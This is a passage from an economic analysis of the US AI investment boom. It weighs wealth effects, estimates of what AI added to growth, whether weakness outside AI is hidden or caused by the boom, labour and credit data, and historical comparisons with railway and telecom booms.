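Half of consumption growth seems high if it comes only from one year's gains in shares. American households owned roughly $40 trillion of shares, and the S&P 500 rose about 16 percent in 2025. If their holdings rose in line with the index, they gained about $5.6 trillion. At 2.7 cents per dollar, they would spend an extra $150 billion, about a third of that year's consumption growth. To reach half, the rest would have to come from other assets or from earlier share gains that households had not yet spent. Those earlier gains were large, since the index rose by about 80 percent between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025.

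*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) gets around the measurement problem by comparing US counties. It estimates each county's share wealth from dividends reported on tax returns, plus an allowance for retirement accounts. When the stock market rises, a county with many shareholders gains more than one with few, although both belong to the same national economy. If shareholders spend some of their gains, businesses that serve local people, such as restaurants, should hire more workers, while factories that sell to the whole country should not.

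As expected, employment in the richer counties rose in local services but not in industries that sell elsewhere, which makes it unlikely that those counties were doing better for some other reason. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculated that, two years after a gain in share wealth, households spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar. Their result is the more convincing of the two, although it relies on a model to infer household spending from local jobs.

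Older studies disagree more. Some that used national data found effects of up to about 6 cents, while some that compared states found almost none. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) estimates that consumption responds more strongly to share wealth than it used to, which would make old estimates too low for today.

Chinn took a $3 trillion fall in share values as his benchmark in early November. The table shows how much yearly spending would fall under different estimates, for that loss and for a $10 trillion loss. Josh Bivens uses the 2-cent figure.

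| Estimate (cents per dollar) | Source | $3 trillion loss ($ billion a year) | $10 trillion loss ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bivens | 60 | 200 |
| 2.7 | Bigot and Espic | 81 | 270 |
| 3.2 | Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 96 | 320 |
| 6 | High end of older national studies | 180 | 600 |

If households cut annual spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar they lose, a $3 trillion loss would reduce spending by $81 billion a year, about 0.24 percent of GDP or 0.35 percent of consumption. Consumption grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the whole effect came within a year, which is faster than households usually react, consumption growth would slow from that rate to a little over 2 percent.

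The autumn's losses were briefly much larger. Investors lost close to $10 trillion between October 6 and November 20, according to *The Market's Tanking. Time to Rationally Panic?* (Kotlikoff, 2026). Foreigners bore some of those losses, and by December 4 the S&P 500 had recovered more than two-fifths of its fall. Households are unlikely to have changed their spending much in the meantime.

The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares and share funds that households hold, while the bottom half own about 1 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's distributional accounts. Rich people spend only a small part of an extra dollar, which helps explain why each extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by only a few cents. But Americans own so much in shares that those cents add up. Shares made up nearly 40 percent of gross household wealth in the United States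 in 2025, compared with 15 percent in France, so the same fall in share prices would reduce consumption more in the United States. If richer customers cut back, people who own no shares, such as many waiters and builders, would also lose work.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20 percent rise in share prices increases the total hours Americans work by at least 0.7 percent after two years, "unless countered by monetary policy". If a fall in share prices reduces hours in the same proportion, the S&P 500's 11.6 percent fall by November 20 would have reduced them by at least 0.4 percent, had it lasted and the Fed not responded. The Fed does respond in Furman's simulation, which is one reason his effects are smaller.

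### "Basically in a recession"

In a Columbia Business School article, Van Nieuwerburgh says the United States would "basically be in a recession" without data centres. The article bases this on the claim that AI infrastructure was driving nearly all US growth by late 2025. Only figures that do not subtract imports come close to supporting that claim.

The fourth quarter of 2025 comes closest to supporting the claim that the US economy would have shrunk without the boom. The economy grew at an annual rate of 0.2 percent, and technology investment added 0.8 percentage points before subtracting imports. Subtracting that contribution gives a contraction at an annual rate of 0.6 percent. But the government shutdown alone lowered growth by more than 0.6 points, and the calculation assumes that the money would not have been used for anything else.

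US growth over 2025 as a whole was about 2 percent. In Furman's simulation, removing both the buildout and the share-price boom lowers that growth by less than 0.3 points and leaves unemployment 0.3 points higher by the third quarter of 2026. In a recession, unemployment usually rises by 2 points or more. On this evidence, Van Nieuwerburgh's remark is wrong, or at best fairly describes the arithmetic in one unusual quarter.

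Other estimates are higher. Apollo economist Slok estimated that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Bivens's estimate is the most useful of the high ones because he shows how he calculated it. He put the combined effect of capital spending and the stock market at over a percentage point of growth, as EPI reported.

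His notes, published by the Economic Policy Institute as *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, show where most of that comes from. He starts with the stock market, which was trading at about 40 times earnings. If the ratio fell to 30 and earnings didn't change, households would lose about $10 trillion. If they cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $200 billion less, or 0.65 percent of GDP.

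He then looks at investment in data-centre and power construction, computing equipment, software and research. Together these added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth between 2007 and 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. Bivens attributes the difference, about 0.35 points, to AI. Adding the 0.65 points from shares brings the total to 1 point, though he describes reaching that figure as rounding up "aggressively".

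Most of the gap between Bivens and Furman comes from a few assumptions:

- Bivens leaves imports in his 0.35 points, though he warns that they could easily be a third or more of the equipment. Applying Furman's 75 percent import share would cut the figure to about 0.09.
- The $10 trillion loss covers the whole stock market. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, estimates that AI-related shares supplied only 50 to 60 percent of the market's rise since 2022. Counting only that part would reduce the 0.65 points to about 0.36.
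- Bivens puts the full spending effect into one year and doesn't let interest rates respond. Furman's effects build up over more than two years, and his Fed pushes against them.

The first two changes bring Bivens's total down to about 0.45 points, and the third plausibly accounts for most of the remaining gap between the two estimates. The two economists' views are therefore much closer than their headline numbers. Both think share prices matter at least as much as construction.

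Furman's estimate could also be too low. The share-price boom accounts for half of his 0.6 percent, or about $100 billion a year. If households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, a gain of $3.7 trillion would produce that much spending. Nvidia's market value alone rose by more than that between late 2022 and October 2026. Foreign shareholders, imported consumer goods, slow adjustment and higher interest rates could explain why his estimate isn't higher, but a model with a stronger wealth effect would produce a higher one.

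Bivens doesn't think the United States would be in recession without the AI boom. But he worries that both kinds of spending could disappear quickly, and that losing about a percentage point of growth all at once might push a weak economy into recession.

### Productivity

None of these estimates accounts for the possibility that AI is already helping Americans produce more per hour. Furman left this effect out of his simulation, along with any direct productivity gain from the new equipment. He believes a small effect is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

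US output per hour grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. CSIS, a Washington research institute, considers the data too limited to show how much of the faster growth AI caused.

The timing suggests that AI caused little of the pickup in productivity. Carollo and colleagues at the Fed find that the pickup mostly predates generative AI, and that AI's effect on productivity across the economy has been small so far. Few firms use AI intensively, so it can't raise the national average much. The Fed economists do expect large and lasting gains eventually. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, and both the models and their use have advanced since then.

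Even a small productivity gain from AI would change the estimate of growth without the boom. Productivity growth has been 1.1 percentage points a year faster since 2022 than before the pandemic, which adds up to more than 4 percent of output over four years. If AI were responsible for a tenth of that, it would have raised GDP by more than 0.4 percent, a larger effect than Furman finds for the whole data-centre buildout. A fall in AI shares would not necessarily erase that gain, since companies could keep using the software. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman in *bubbel trubbel* (2026) that AI was "probably a bubble" but was also likely to raise productivity significantly.

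A gain of that size would be very hard to detect. Bivens reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade, after allowing for the technologies it would replace. Even that optimistic forecast is slightly smaller than the pickup in productivity growth that has already happened, mostly for reasons other than AI.

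## Weakness outside AI, and whether the boom hides it or causes it

American business investment has reached its largest share of GDP since 1982, according to Furman. Yet companies are building far fewer factories than a year ago, and housing construction has mostly been shrinking. Some commentators conclude that AI is hiding weakness in the rest of the economy, and others that AI is causing it. A bust would expose any weakness that AI had hidden, but would bring some relief to industries that AI had squeezed.

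### What would have to be true

In November 2025 the investment website Advisor Perspectives (2025) argued that AI spending was "masking broader economic weakness". A month later Deutsche Bank's analysts thought the country would have been "close to recession" that year without technology spending, as Edwards (2025) reported in *A huge chunk of U.S. GDP growth is being kept alive*. Put precisely, the claim is that national averages look healthy only because a few companies' spending and share prices offset decline elsewhere. It needs four things to be true:

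- Activity outside AI is shrinking, or is at least much weaker than usual. Growing more slowly than AI isn't enough.
- AI adds enough to GDP, after imports, to make up the difference.
- Jobs and pay are weak too, because a few companies with few employees can't do much to hold them up.
- The boom isn't itself causing the decline. If it were, subtracting AI would not reveal how the economy would look without it.

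The second condition limits how much weakness AI could be hiding. On the estimates in the previous two sections, AI investment added at most about 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025, and the investment and share-price booms together have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Effects this small could turn a slight contraction into slight growth, but they could not hide a deep recession.

### Investment and construction

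Some of the best evidence of weakness outside AI comes from investment. Furman calculates that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

Investment outside AI has fallen as a share of GDP but risen by roughly 13 percent in dollars, because GDP grew from an average of about $28.5 trillion a year in 2023–24 to an annual rate of about $33.6 trillion now. Inflation probably accounts for more than half of the increase in investment. Furman's figure still includes software, which is growing quickly. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) leaves out software and power stations as well, and finds that the rest of business investment is below its recent peak after inflation. Investment outside AI has therefore stagnated or fallen slightly since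 2024 after inflation, a smaller decline than its falling share of GDP suggests.

Adjusted for costs, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13 percent in a year, according to Furman. Spending on factories fell 22 percent, and spending on offices and warehouses fell 13 percent each. Spending on power, which includes oil and gas projects, rose 6 percent, and some of that was probably for data centres.

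Growth in equipment investment varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics found that investment in computers and communications equipment grew at an annual rate of 61 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while investment in other equipment fell at an annual rate of 17 percent. Its analyst Oliver Allen called the decline "worryingly broad-based" (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). A 17 percent annual rate of decline means a fall of about 4.5 percent within the quarter, which is still bad. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in industrial equipment was growing at an annual rate of almost 25 percent, though that category includes transformers and turbines for data centres. Baker finds that real spending on equipment other than computers has barely risen in two years.

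### Housing and small companies

Housing construction fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter and has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, according to Baker. Builders' measure of buyer visits to new homes dropped to 18 in early October, its lowest in almost 15 years. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, whose note Lichtenberg quotes, estimates that builders will start 1.32 million homes this year, the fewest since 2019. Goldman Sachs expects housing investment to fall faster in the fourth quarter, at a rate of 5 percent.

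Housing investment is a little under 4 percent of GDP, so the third-quarter fall took only about 0.1 percentage points off growth. A slump like this can hurt builders and would-be buyers but barely affect GDP, with or without an AI boom.

Small companies were doing badly in late 2025. The payroll company ADP estimated that businesses with fewer than 50 employees cut 120,000 jobs that November, while larger ones added about 90,000. S&P Global counted 717 bankruptcies among larger companies from January to November, the most for that period since 2010. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2025) argued in November that AI was diverting capital and energy from manufacturers and smaller businesses. But new tariffs also hurt small importers that year, because small importers had less power than large companies to make suppliers share the cost. These figures also predate the recovery in manufacturing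 in 2026, so they don't show how small companies fared after it.

### Rich and poor households

The rate at which borrowers newly fall behind has been fairly stable for almost two years, even though the share of credit card balances at least 90 days overdue rose from 7.6 percent in late 2022 to 12.8 percent in early 2026. That level led to comparisons with the Great Recession, but Lee, Mangrum and colleagues (2026) at the New York Fed explain in *How Distressed Are Consumers?* that most of the increase comes from old debts, which lenders have already written off as losses but now keep reporting for longer.

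By the third quarter of 2026, that rate had edged down to 6.9 percent of card balances a year, compared with 5.2 percent before the pandemic, according to *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026). Card debt reached a record $1.29 trillion, but it had grown only about 4 percent in a year, barely faster than prices. *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) reports that 5 percent of all household debt was in some kind of trouble, up 0.3 percentage points in a quarter but similar to the level before the pandemic.

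These averages hide a wide gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods. In the poorest, 10.3 percent of card balances became seriously overdue in the past year, compared with 4.4 percent in the richest, according to the New York Fed's *A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income* (2026). Bragg notes that the gap has widened since 2022. Mortgages followed a similar pattern. MNI's *Lower Income US Borrowers See Rise In Delinquencies* reports that the share of borrowers at least 90 days late in the poorest areas rose from 0.5 percent in 2021 to 3.0 percent at the end of 2025. The 2021 rate was unusually low because pandemic relief let many people pause their payments.

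Spending is even more uneven. The top 10 percent of consumers by income spend as much on discretionary purchases as the bottom 70 percent, according to Bank of America Institute figures in eMarketer's *Credit card delinquencies are at levels not seen since the Great Recession*. Wage growth can't explain the recent strength of consumption. Baker calculates that, after inflation, total wages rose just 0.6 percent in the year to the third quarter, while consumption rose 2.5 percent. He thinks people are drawing on their savings and, more importantly, that richer households are spending their gains from shares.

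The evidence for hidden weakness is stronger for consumption than for the economy as a whole, and rising share prices hide more of it than data-centre construction does. But they mostly hide a gap between rich and poor households. If poorer households were in steep decline, more of them would be falling behind on their loans than a year ago, and the New York Fed's data don't show that.

Consumer spending had weakened by the autumn. In real terms, it was flat in September on first estimates and stalled again in October. Brown notes that incomes jumped 0.7 percent in October and that people saved more of their income. AI shares had only started to fall by then, so their fall is an unlikely cause. Goldman Sachs had expected a slowdown anyway as the effect of government stimulus earlier in the year faded.

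### Jobs

The unemployment rate is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI is hiding a recession. It fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025. The rate counts every worker equally, so Nvidia, with a few tens of thousands of employees, has almost no effect on it.

Employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, the most since May 2024, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). That is about 1.1 vacancies for each of the 6.9 million unemployed. In October the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 197,000, the lowest since 1969, when the labour force was less than half its present size.

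Manufacturing has turned round as well. Part of Rosa & Roubini's case was that it had contracted in 34 of the previous 36 months. The Institute for Supply Management's index, which is above 50 when manufacturing is expanding, reached 55.4 in November 2026, its eleventh month of expansion in a row. The index is based on how many purchasing managers report improvement or decline, not how large the change is, so a few giant orders can't lift it far. But some of those managers are busy because of AI. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month.

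Total employment nevertheless fell by 6,000 in November, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (CBS News, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The estimated loss comes from a survey of employers with a margin of error of roughly 125,000 jobs either way at 90 percent confidence. The true change could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 130,000 to a gain of 120,000, which is why the Bureau of Labor Statistics called employment "essentially unchanged" (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026).

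US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November after adding 144,000 in October. Averaging the two months to reduce noise gives a gain of 69,000 a month, close to the average of 67,000 over the year before November, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). On this evidence, hiring is slow but has not suddenly slowed further, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics also cut its estimates for September and October by 78,000 in total.

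The new jobs are concentrated in a few industries. Health care added 17,000 jobs in November, while the rest of the private sector lost about 11,000. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000, and transport and warehousing lost 13,000.

The low unemployment rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. The monthly fall is too small to mean much in a survey of about 60,000 households. The yearly fall is more significant, although routine changes to population estimates may account for part of it. If all of those million people were looking for work, the unemployment rate would be a little over 4.5 percent, which is still low. The true effect is smaller, because many of them have retired or left the country.

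Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that employers can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants work has it. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a country with little hiring or firing.

The pay data support Long's view. If employers were competing for scarce workers, wage growth should be picking up, but hourly pay rose only 3 percent in a year, the slowest in more than five years and less than inflation of 3.7 percent. Weinberg is right that people with jobs are keeping them, and a recession would normally bring far more layoffs. AI may also be reducing some hiring by doing the work. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but little in the labour market as a whole.

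### Hidden, caused or unrelated

Weakness outside AI could have three explanations. Demand might be weak across the whole economy, with AI spending hiding the weakness. AI spending might be crowding out other activity by raising interest rates and prices and using up skilled labour. Or particular industries might be struggling for reasons specific to them.

The claims that AI hides weakness and that it crowds out other investment depend on opposite conditions, though people often make both. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), Krugman argues that data centres are displacing investment elsewhere, and explains that crowding out requires an economy near full employment. In a slump, extra spending may raise other investment because businesses have more customers. With unemployment at 4 percent, crowding out is more plausible for the country as a whole, though a region or trade with many idle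 workers could be different.

These explanations are hard to tell apart. In construction, for example, builders put up fewer factories and warehouses this year, but employment was still rising slightly in November. Data centres may have hired workers whom factory projects no longer needed, in which case AI was hiding a slump. Or they may have outbid factory owners for electricians, in which case AI was causing one. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

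| Evidence | AI conceals general weakness | AI crowds out other activity | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders' pay and prices | Weak in most trades | Rising fastest in trades that data centres use | No clear link to data centres |
| Where the decline is worst | Nearly everywhere | Near data centres, and in businesses that need the same workers, chips or credit | In industries hit by tariffs, fuel prices or lost subsidies |
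| If AI spending falls | Unemployment rises and little replaces the lost work | Other investment recovers as costs and interest rates fall | The decline continues much as before |

The most convincing test would compare counties that have large data-centre projects to similar counties that have none, much as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues did for share wealth. If factory projects stalled mainly where data centres were hiring, that would be strong evidence of crowding out.

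### How AI could crowd out other investment

Baker thinks competition for workers and materials now matters more than interest rates, and points to widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers. He adds that deportations have made the shortage worse, so AI is not the only cause.

Furman's figures suggest that competition for labour can't explain all of the fall in other private investment. That investment has fallen by 0.7 percent of GDP, while the extra data-centre spending that goes to American producers is only about 0.33 percent of GDP. Even if every dollar of that spending displaced a dollar of other investment, it would account for less than half of the fall. The effect could be larger in a few places, because a company that can't find electricians to build a factory may postpone the whole project.

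Computer prices are rising fast, so any business that replaces its office computers bears some of the cost of the AI boom. Carollo and colleagues find that prices of components such as memory chips have climbed, and that AI has raised overall inflation. The Federal Reserve considers overall inflation when it sets interest rates, so higher chip prices could eventually raise mortgage costs too.

*Interest rates.* Imported servers use no American builders, but someone still has to pay for them. A country's investment must equal its own saving plus what it borrows from abroad:

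Investment = national saving + net borrowing from abroad

Furman finds that the trade balance, which largely determines how much the country borrows from abroad, has stayed roughly the same during the boom. So more investment in AI requires either more saving at home or less investment in other things. Higher interest rates help bring about both.

Ten-year government bond yields have risen by about 1 percentage point in a year. Baker says the general view is that AI accounts for most of the rise, but he isn't sure, because investors may instead expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher. Stephen Miran, a former White House economist, attributes high real interest rates to rapid growth ahead. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) casts doubt on this, because past data show no clear link between the two.

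Furman's simulation also suggests that AI explains only part of the rise in yields. A boom of the size he estimates would lead the Fed to raise its rate by about 0.3 percentage points within a year, and long-term yields usually move less than the Fed's rate. The simulation leaves out any extra inflation from chip prices and the effect of the hyperscalers' record bond sales, so it may understate AI's effect on yields.

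Higher rates have clearly hurt housing. The 30-year mortgage rate was 7.32 percent in late October, more than a percentage point higher than a year earlier. Kelly notes that this is slightly below the average of the past 50 years, but house prices are now much higher relative to incomes than in most of those years.

The link from interest rates to business investment is weaker. *The Investment Channel of Monetary Policy* (Drechsel, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) estimates how individual companies responded to changes in monetary policy. Most companies hardly changed their investment most of the time, and only about 5 percent of the observations showed a strong response. If that holds now, more expensive credit is a poor explanation for the fall in factory and office building, unless the companies that do respond are large.

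AI companies have so far been unusually insensitive to interest rates. In *AI's Insensitivity to Interest Rates Is a Problem for the Fed*, the investment firm Apollo argues that AI is draining capital, power and labour from housing and car making. It compares this to "Dutch disease", a term for the harm that a natural gas boom did to Dutch manufacturing. To slow the economy, the Fed has to rely on industries that do respond to interest rates. However, Econbrowser expects hyperscalers to become more sensitive to rates, "perhaps dramatically", as they borrow more.

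### Causes that have little to do with AI

The fall in factory construction followed a boom. After Congress approved subsidies for chip plants and clean energy in 2022, spending on new factories peaked in 2024 at roughly three times its 2021 level. Most subsidised projects were always going to finish, and the government has since withdrawn some of its support for clean energy. A 22 percent fall from such a high level would be unsurprising even without any data-centre construction.

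The weakness in offices and warehouses has causes other than the AI boom. Companies need less office space because many people work from home, and developers built too many warehouses when online shopping surged during the pandemic. Tariffs also raise the cost of any new building, and the United States doubled its tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50 percent in June 2025.

Fuel prices explain much of the strain on poorer households better than AI does. Petrol rose by about $1.54 a gallon, to $4.53, in the months after war with Iran began in early 2026, according to eMarketer's *Consumers are weathering financial headwinds, but banks risk losing middle-income borrowers*. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, was still above $91 a barrel on December 4. Expensive oil also adds to inflation, which reached 3.8 percent in October on the Fed's preferred measure. Investors see a roughly 95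 percent chance that the Fed will raise rates at its December 8–9 meeting, according to Xinhua.

Arrears in poor neighbourhoods began to pull away from those in rich ones in 2022, about two years before data-centre spending rose above its trend, so the boom can't have started the divergence. But factory building peaked at about the time the AI boom took off, so timing alone can't show whether data centres contributed to its decline.

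On present evidence, the AI boom has probably worsened the housing slump, mainly through interest rates, and delayed some other building by taking scarce workers. Lost subsidies, remote work and earlier overbuilding seem enough to explain most of the fall in factory, office and warehouse construction. The idea that the boom is hiding general economic weakness fits the data least well, because such weakness should have caused more layoffs.

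### Figures that a few companies can distort

Economists often judge private demand by adding consumer spending to fixed investment, leaving out government, trade and inventories. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, notes that this measure grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter, faster than GDP, and was forecast to grow at 2.9 percent in the fourth. The measure is a poor guide to strength outside AI because it includes spending on imported servers without subtracting the imports. Computers and software probably supplied about 1.7 points of the 5.8. The remaining 4 points would still be strong growth, though some of it came from shareholders spending their gains.

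Other common indicators have similar problems:

- **Corporate profits.** Profits rose by $206 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter, according to BEA. Nvidia alone earns about $260 billion a year, so a good year there can make American business look healthier in general. EPI reports that profits have actually fallen markedly as a share of non-financial companies' income since 2022. BEA at least replaces companies' own depreciation with its own estimates, which avoids the argument about how long chips last.
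- **Trade.** The part of the trade deficit due to AI has surged while the rest has shrunk, Furman finds. A stable total can therefore hide two large changes. The monthly deficit in goods then widened from $135.1 billion in September to $149.5 billion in October, and a jump like that says little about whether American exporters are losing customers.
- **Productivity.** Suppose 99 workers each produce $100,000 a year and one worker at a chip designer produces $1 million. If the designer's output rises by half, average productivity rises 4.6 percent, although the other 99 produce exactly what they did before.
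- **Tax receipts.** Rising shares bring in more tax on capital gains and on employees' stock awards, especially in California, which gets a large part of its income tax from its richest residents. But since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once, so the same boom reduces corporate tax receipts.

Econbrowser's recession index uses only GDP, so its low reading of 3.5 percent in October can't be used to test the claim that the AI boom is hiding weakness in the rest of the economy.

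Measures that count people or businesses are harder for a few rich companies to distort. They include the unemployment rate, new benefit claims, the number of industries adding jobs, median pay, the manufacturing survey and the rate at which borrowers newly fall behind. Most of them looked sound in late 2026, but median pay and the number of industries adding jobs looked weak. The main drawback of these measures is that several respond slowly, because employers usually stop hiring before they lay people off and many borrowers use up their savings before they miss a payment.

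## What earlier investment booms show

In May 2007 US unemployment was 4.4 percent, and the worst recession since the 1930s began seven months later. Earlier booms show that ordinary economic data can give little warning of a downturn, and that the damage when a boom ends varies greatly from one boom to another.

### How large the AI boom is by comparison

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres, power and computing equipment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. The table compares this with his figures for earlier American booms. He revised the whole list between his March draft and the September version. The September version's historical figures come from a Brookings interview that 许 published in Chinese.

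| Boom | March draft (% of GDP a year) | September version (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.66 |
| Railways | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Electrification | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Interstate motorways | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Telecommunications and fibre | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8 | 3.63 |

The AI figure is a forecast, while the others measure actual spending. AI spending so far is smaller. Furman's estimate for 2026, which includes ordinary office computers, is 2.5 percent of GDP. Even if spending had been that high in 2025, it would have to average about 4 percent over the next six years to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's projection.

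The historical figures are rough too. The electrification estimate fell by half in six months, and Van Nieuwerburgh warned in the interview that researchers had compiled the historical figures in different ways. The railway figure leaves out locomotives and carriages, and it is an average over two decades, with spending above 4 percent in some years. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* compares peak years instead and gets a different ranking, with railways at 6 percent of GDP, motorways at 2 percent, AI at 1.6 percent and telecommunications at 1.2 percent.

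In March, Van Nieuwerburgh projected spending of $8.2 trillion by multiplying 200 GW of new capacity by $41 billion per gigawatt. In September, he expected developers to finish only 183 GW by 2032, but his projected total rose by $2.1 trillion. One reason is that he now assumed costs would rise by 4 percent a year. Another is that he added the money developers would spend before 2033 on a further 118 GW due to open later.

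At 2025 prices, 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. If developers finished the same capacity each year, rising costs would add about $1.1 trillion, which leaves roughly $1.7 trillion for the later campuses. He also assumed slower GDP growth, which raised the percentage slightly. With the 5 percent nominal growth he used in March, the September figure would be about 3.5 percent.

A third version, in October, cut the total to nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2 percent of GDP, for 188 GW. EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026) notes that neither version explains the change. If costs rise 4 percent a year, the same arithmetic gives about $8.9 trillion for 188 GW, so the October version may leave out the campuses that open after 2032.

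All three versions would make AI the largest boom on the list, but the results depend on which announced projects developers build. The September model assumes developers will abandon 226.9 GW of those projects, more than they will finish by 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

The size of an investment boom is a poor guide to the damage it does when it ends. The US telecommunications and housing booms ended within a decade of each other, but the recessions that followed had little in common. The table gives the main figures for four booms that ended badly. The nineteenth-century figures are historians' reconstructions.

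| | British railways, 1840s | American railways, to 1873 | Telecoms and internet, 1996–2002 | US housing, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment at its height | About 7% of GDP | Over 4% of GDP in some years | About 1.2% of GDP (telecoms only) | 6.7% of GDP |
| Fall in prices | Railway shares, about two-thirds | All US shares, nearly half | Nasdaq composite, 78% | Houses, 27%; S&P 500, 57% |
| Failures | Promoters abandoned about a third of approved mileage | More than 100 railways bankrupt | WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of smaller carriers | About one mortgage in ten seriously overdue or in foreclosure by early 2010 |
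| Recession | Short and fairly mild | 65 months | 8 months; GDP fell less than 0.5% | 18 months; GDP fell about 4% |

### British railways in the 1840s

Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament approved more than 9,000 miles of new railway line, several times the length of the existing network. Companies raised most of the money by selling shares that buyers paid for in instalments. A buyer might put down £5 for a £50 share and owe the other £45 whenever the company called for it. If the share price rose by £5, the buyer had doubled their money without borrowing from a bank, but they still owed the £45 if the price fell.

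British railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but railway construction peaked two years later, because the companies had already signed contracts and could demand the remaining instalments on their shares. Shareholders had to sell other investments, or their railway shares, to pay. In 1847 a poor harvest forced Britain to import food and pay for it in gold. The Bank of England raised its interest rate to 8 percent to protect its reserves, and many merchants and some banks failed.

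The timing matters for AI because the hyperscalers have raised their spending while their shares have fallen. The higher spending doesn't show that they are right about demand, since they, like the railway companies, have commitments that outlast investors' enthusiasm. These include $1.3 trillion of rent on leases that have yet to start.

The bust exposed George Hudson, who controlled about a quarter of Britain's railways. In 1849 shareholders' committees found that he had paid dividends out of capital, which made his lines look profitable, and had sold shares to his own companies at inflated prices. Investors also learned that many lines carried too little traffic to pay the returns they had expected.

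Companies eventually built about 6,200 miles of the railway lines that Parliament approved during the mania, equal to more than half of Britain's present network. But the historian Mark Casson calculated in *The World's First Railway System* (2009) that a planned network of 13,000 miles could have done the work of the 20,000 miles Britain had by 1914. Much of the surplus came from rival companies serving the same towns.

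### American railways before 1873

American companies laid about 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1873, much of it through places with few people. They relied on borrowing far more than the British had. Governments helped with land and loans, particularly for the lines to the Pacific, and bankers sold railway bonds to investors in Europe and the United States. The journalist Derek Thompson contrasts this with AI, which rich private companies mostly pay for.

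In May 1873 the Vienna stock market crashed, and European investors lost interest in American bonds. Jay Cooke's bank had been selling bonds for the Northern Pacific, a railway planned from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast. When buyers disappeared, the bank funded the railway itself, partly with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. The bank failed on September 18, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

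In *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, Tiarsmith (2026) attributes a five-year depression to the 1873 crash. The official dating committee puts the contraction at 65 months, still the longest on record in America. But prices and wages fell for longer than production did, and later estimates suggest that industrial output was growing again well before 1879.

The bust revealed how many railroad lines could not earn the interest on their bonds. But fraud can come to light without a crash. The most famous fraud of the period came out before the bust, in 1872, when a newspaper reported that insiders at the Union Pacific had hired their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, at inflated prices and given its shares to members of Congress.

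The tracks stayed in use under new owners, and the network nearly tripled between 1873 and 1900. More railway busts followed in the 1880s and 1890s. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how the surviving railways merged until, by the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the mileage. Bondholders' money had given farmers and manufacturers cheap track, but many of them had only one railway to choose from.

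### Telecommunications and the internet, 1996 to 2002

The United States opened its telephone markets to competition in 1996, as the internet was spreading. American telecommunications companies raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Several built long-distance fibre networks along the same routes. The companies financed their spending with bonds, bank loans and new shares, and many smaller ones also borrowed from their equipment suppliers.

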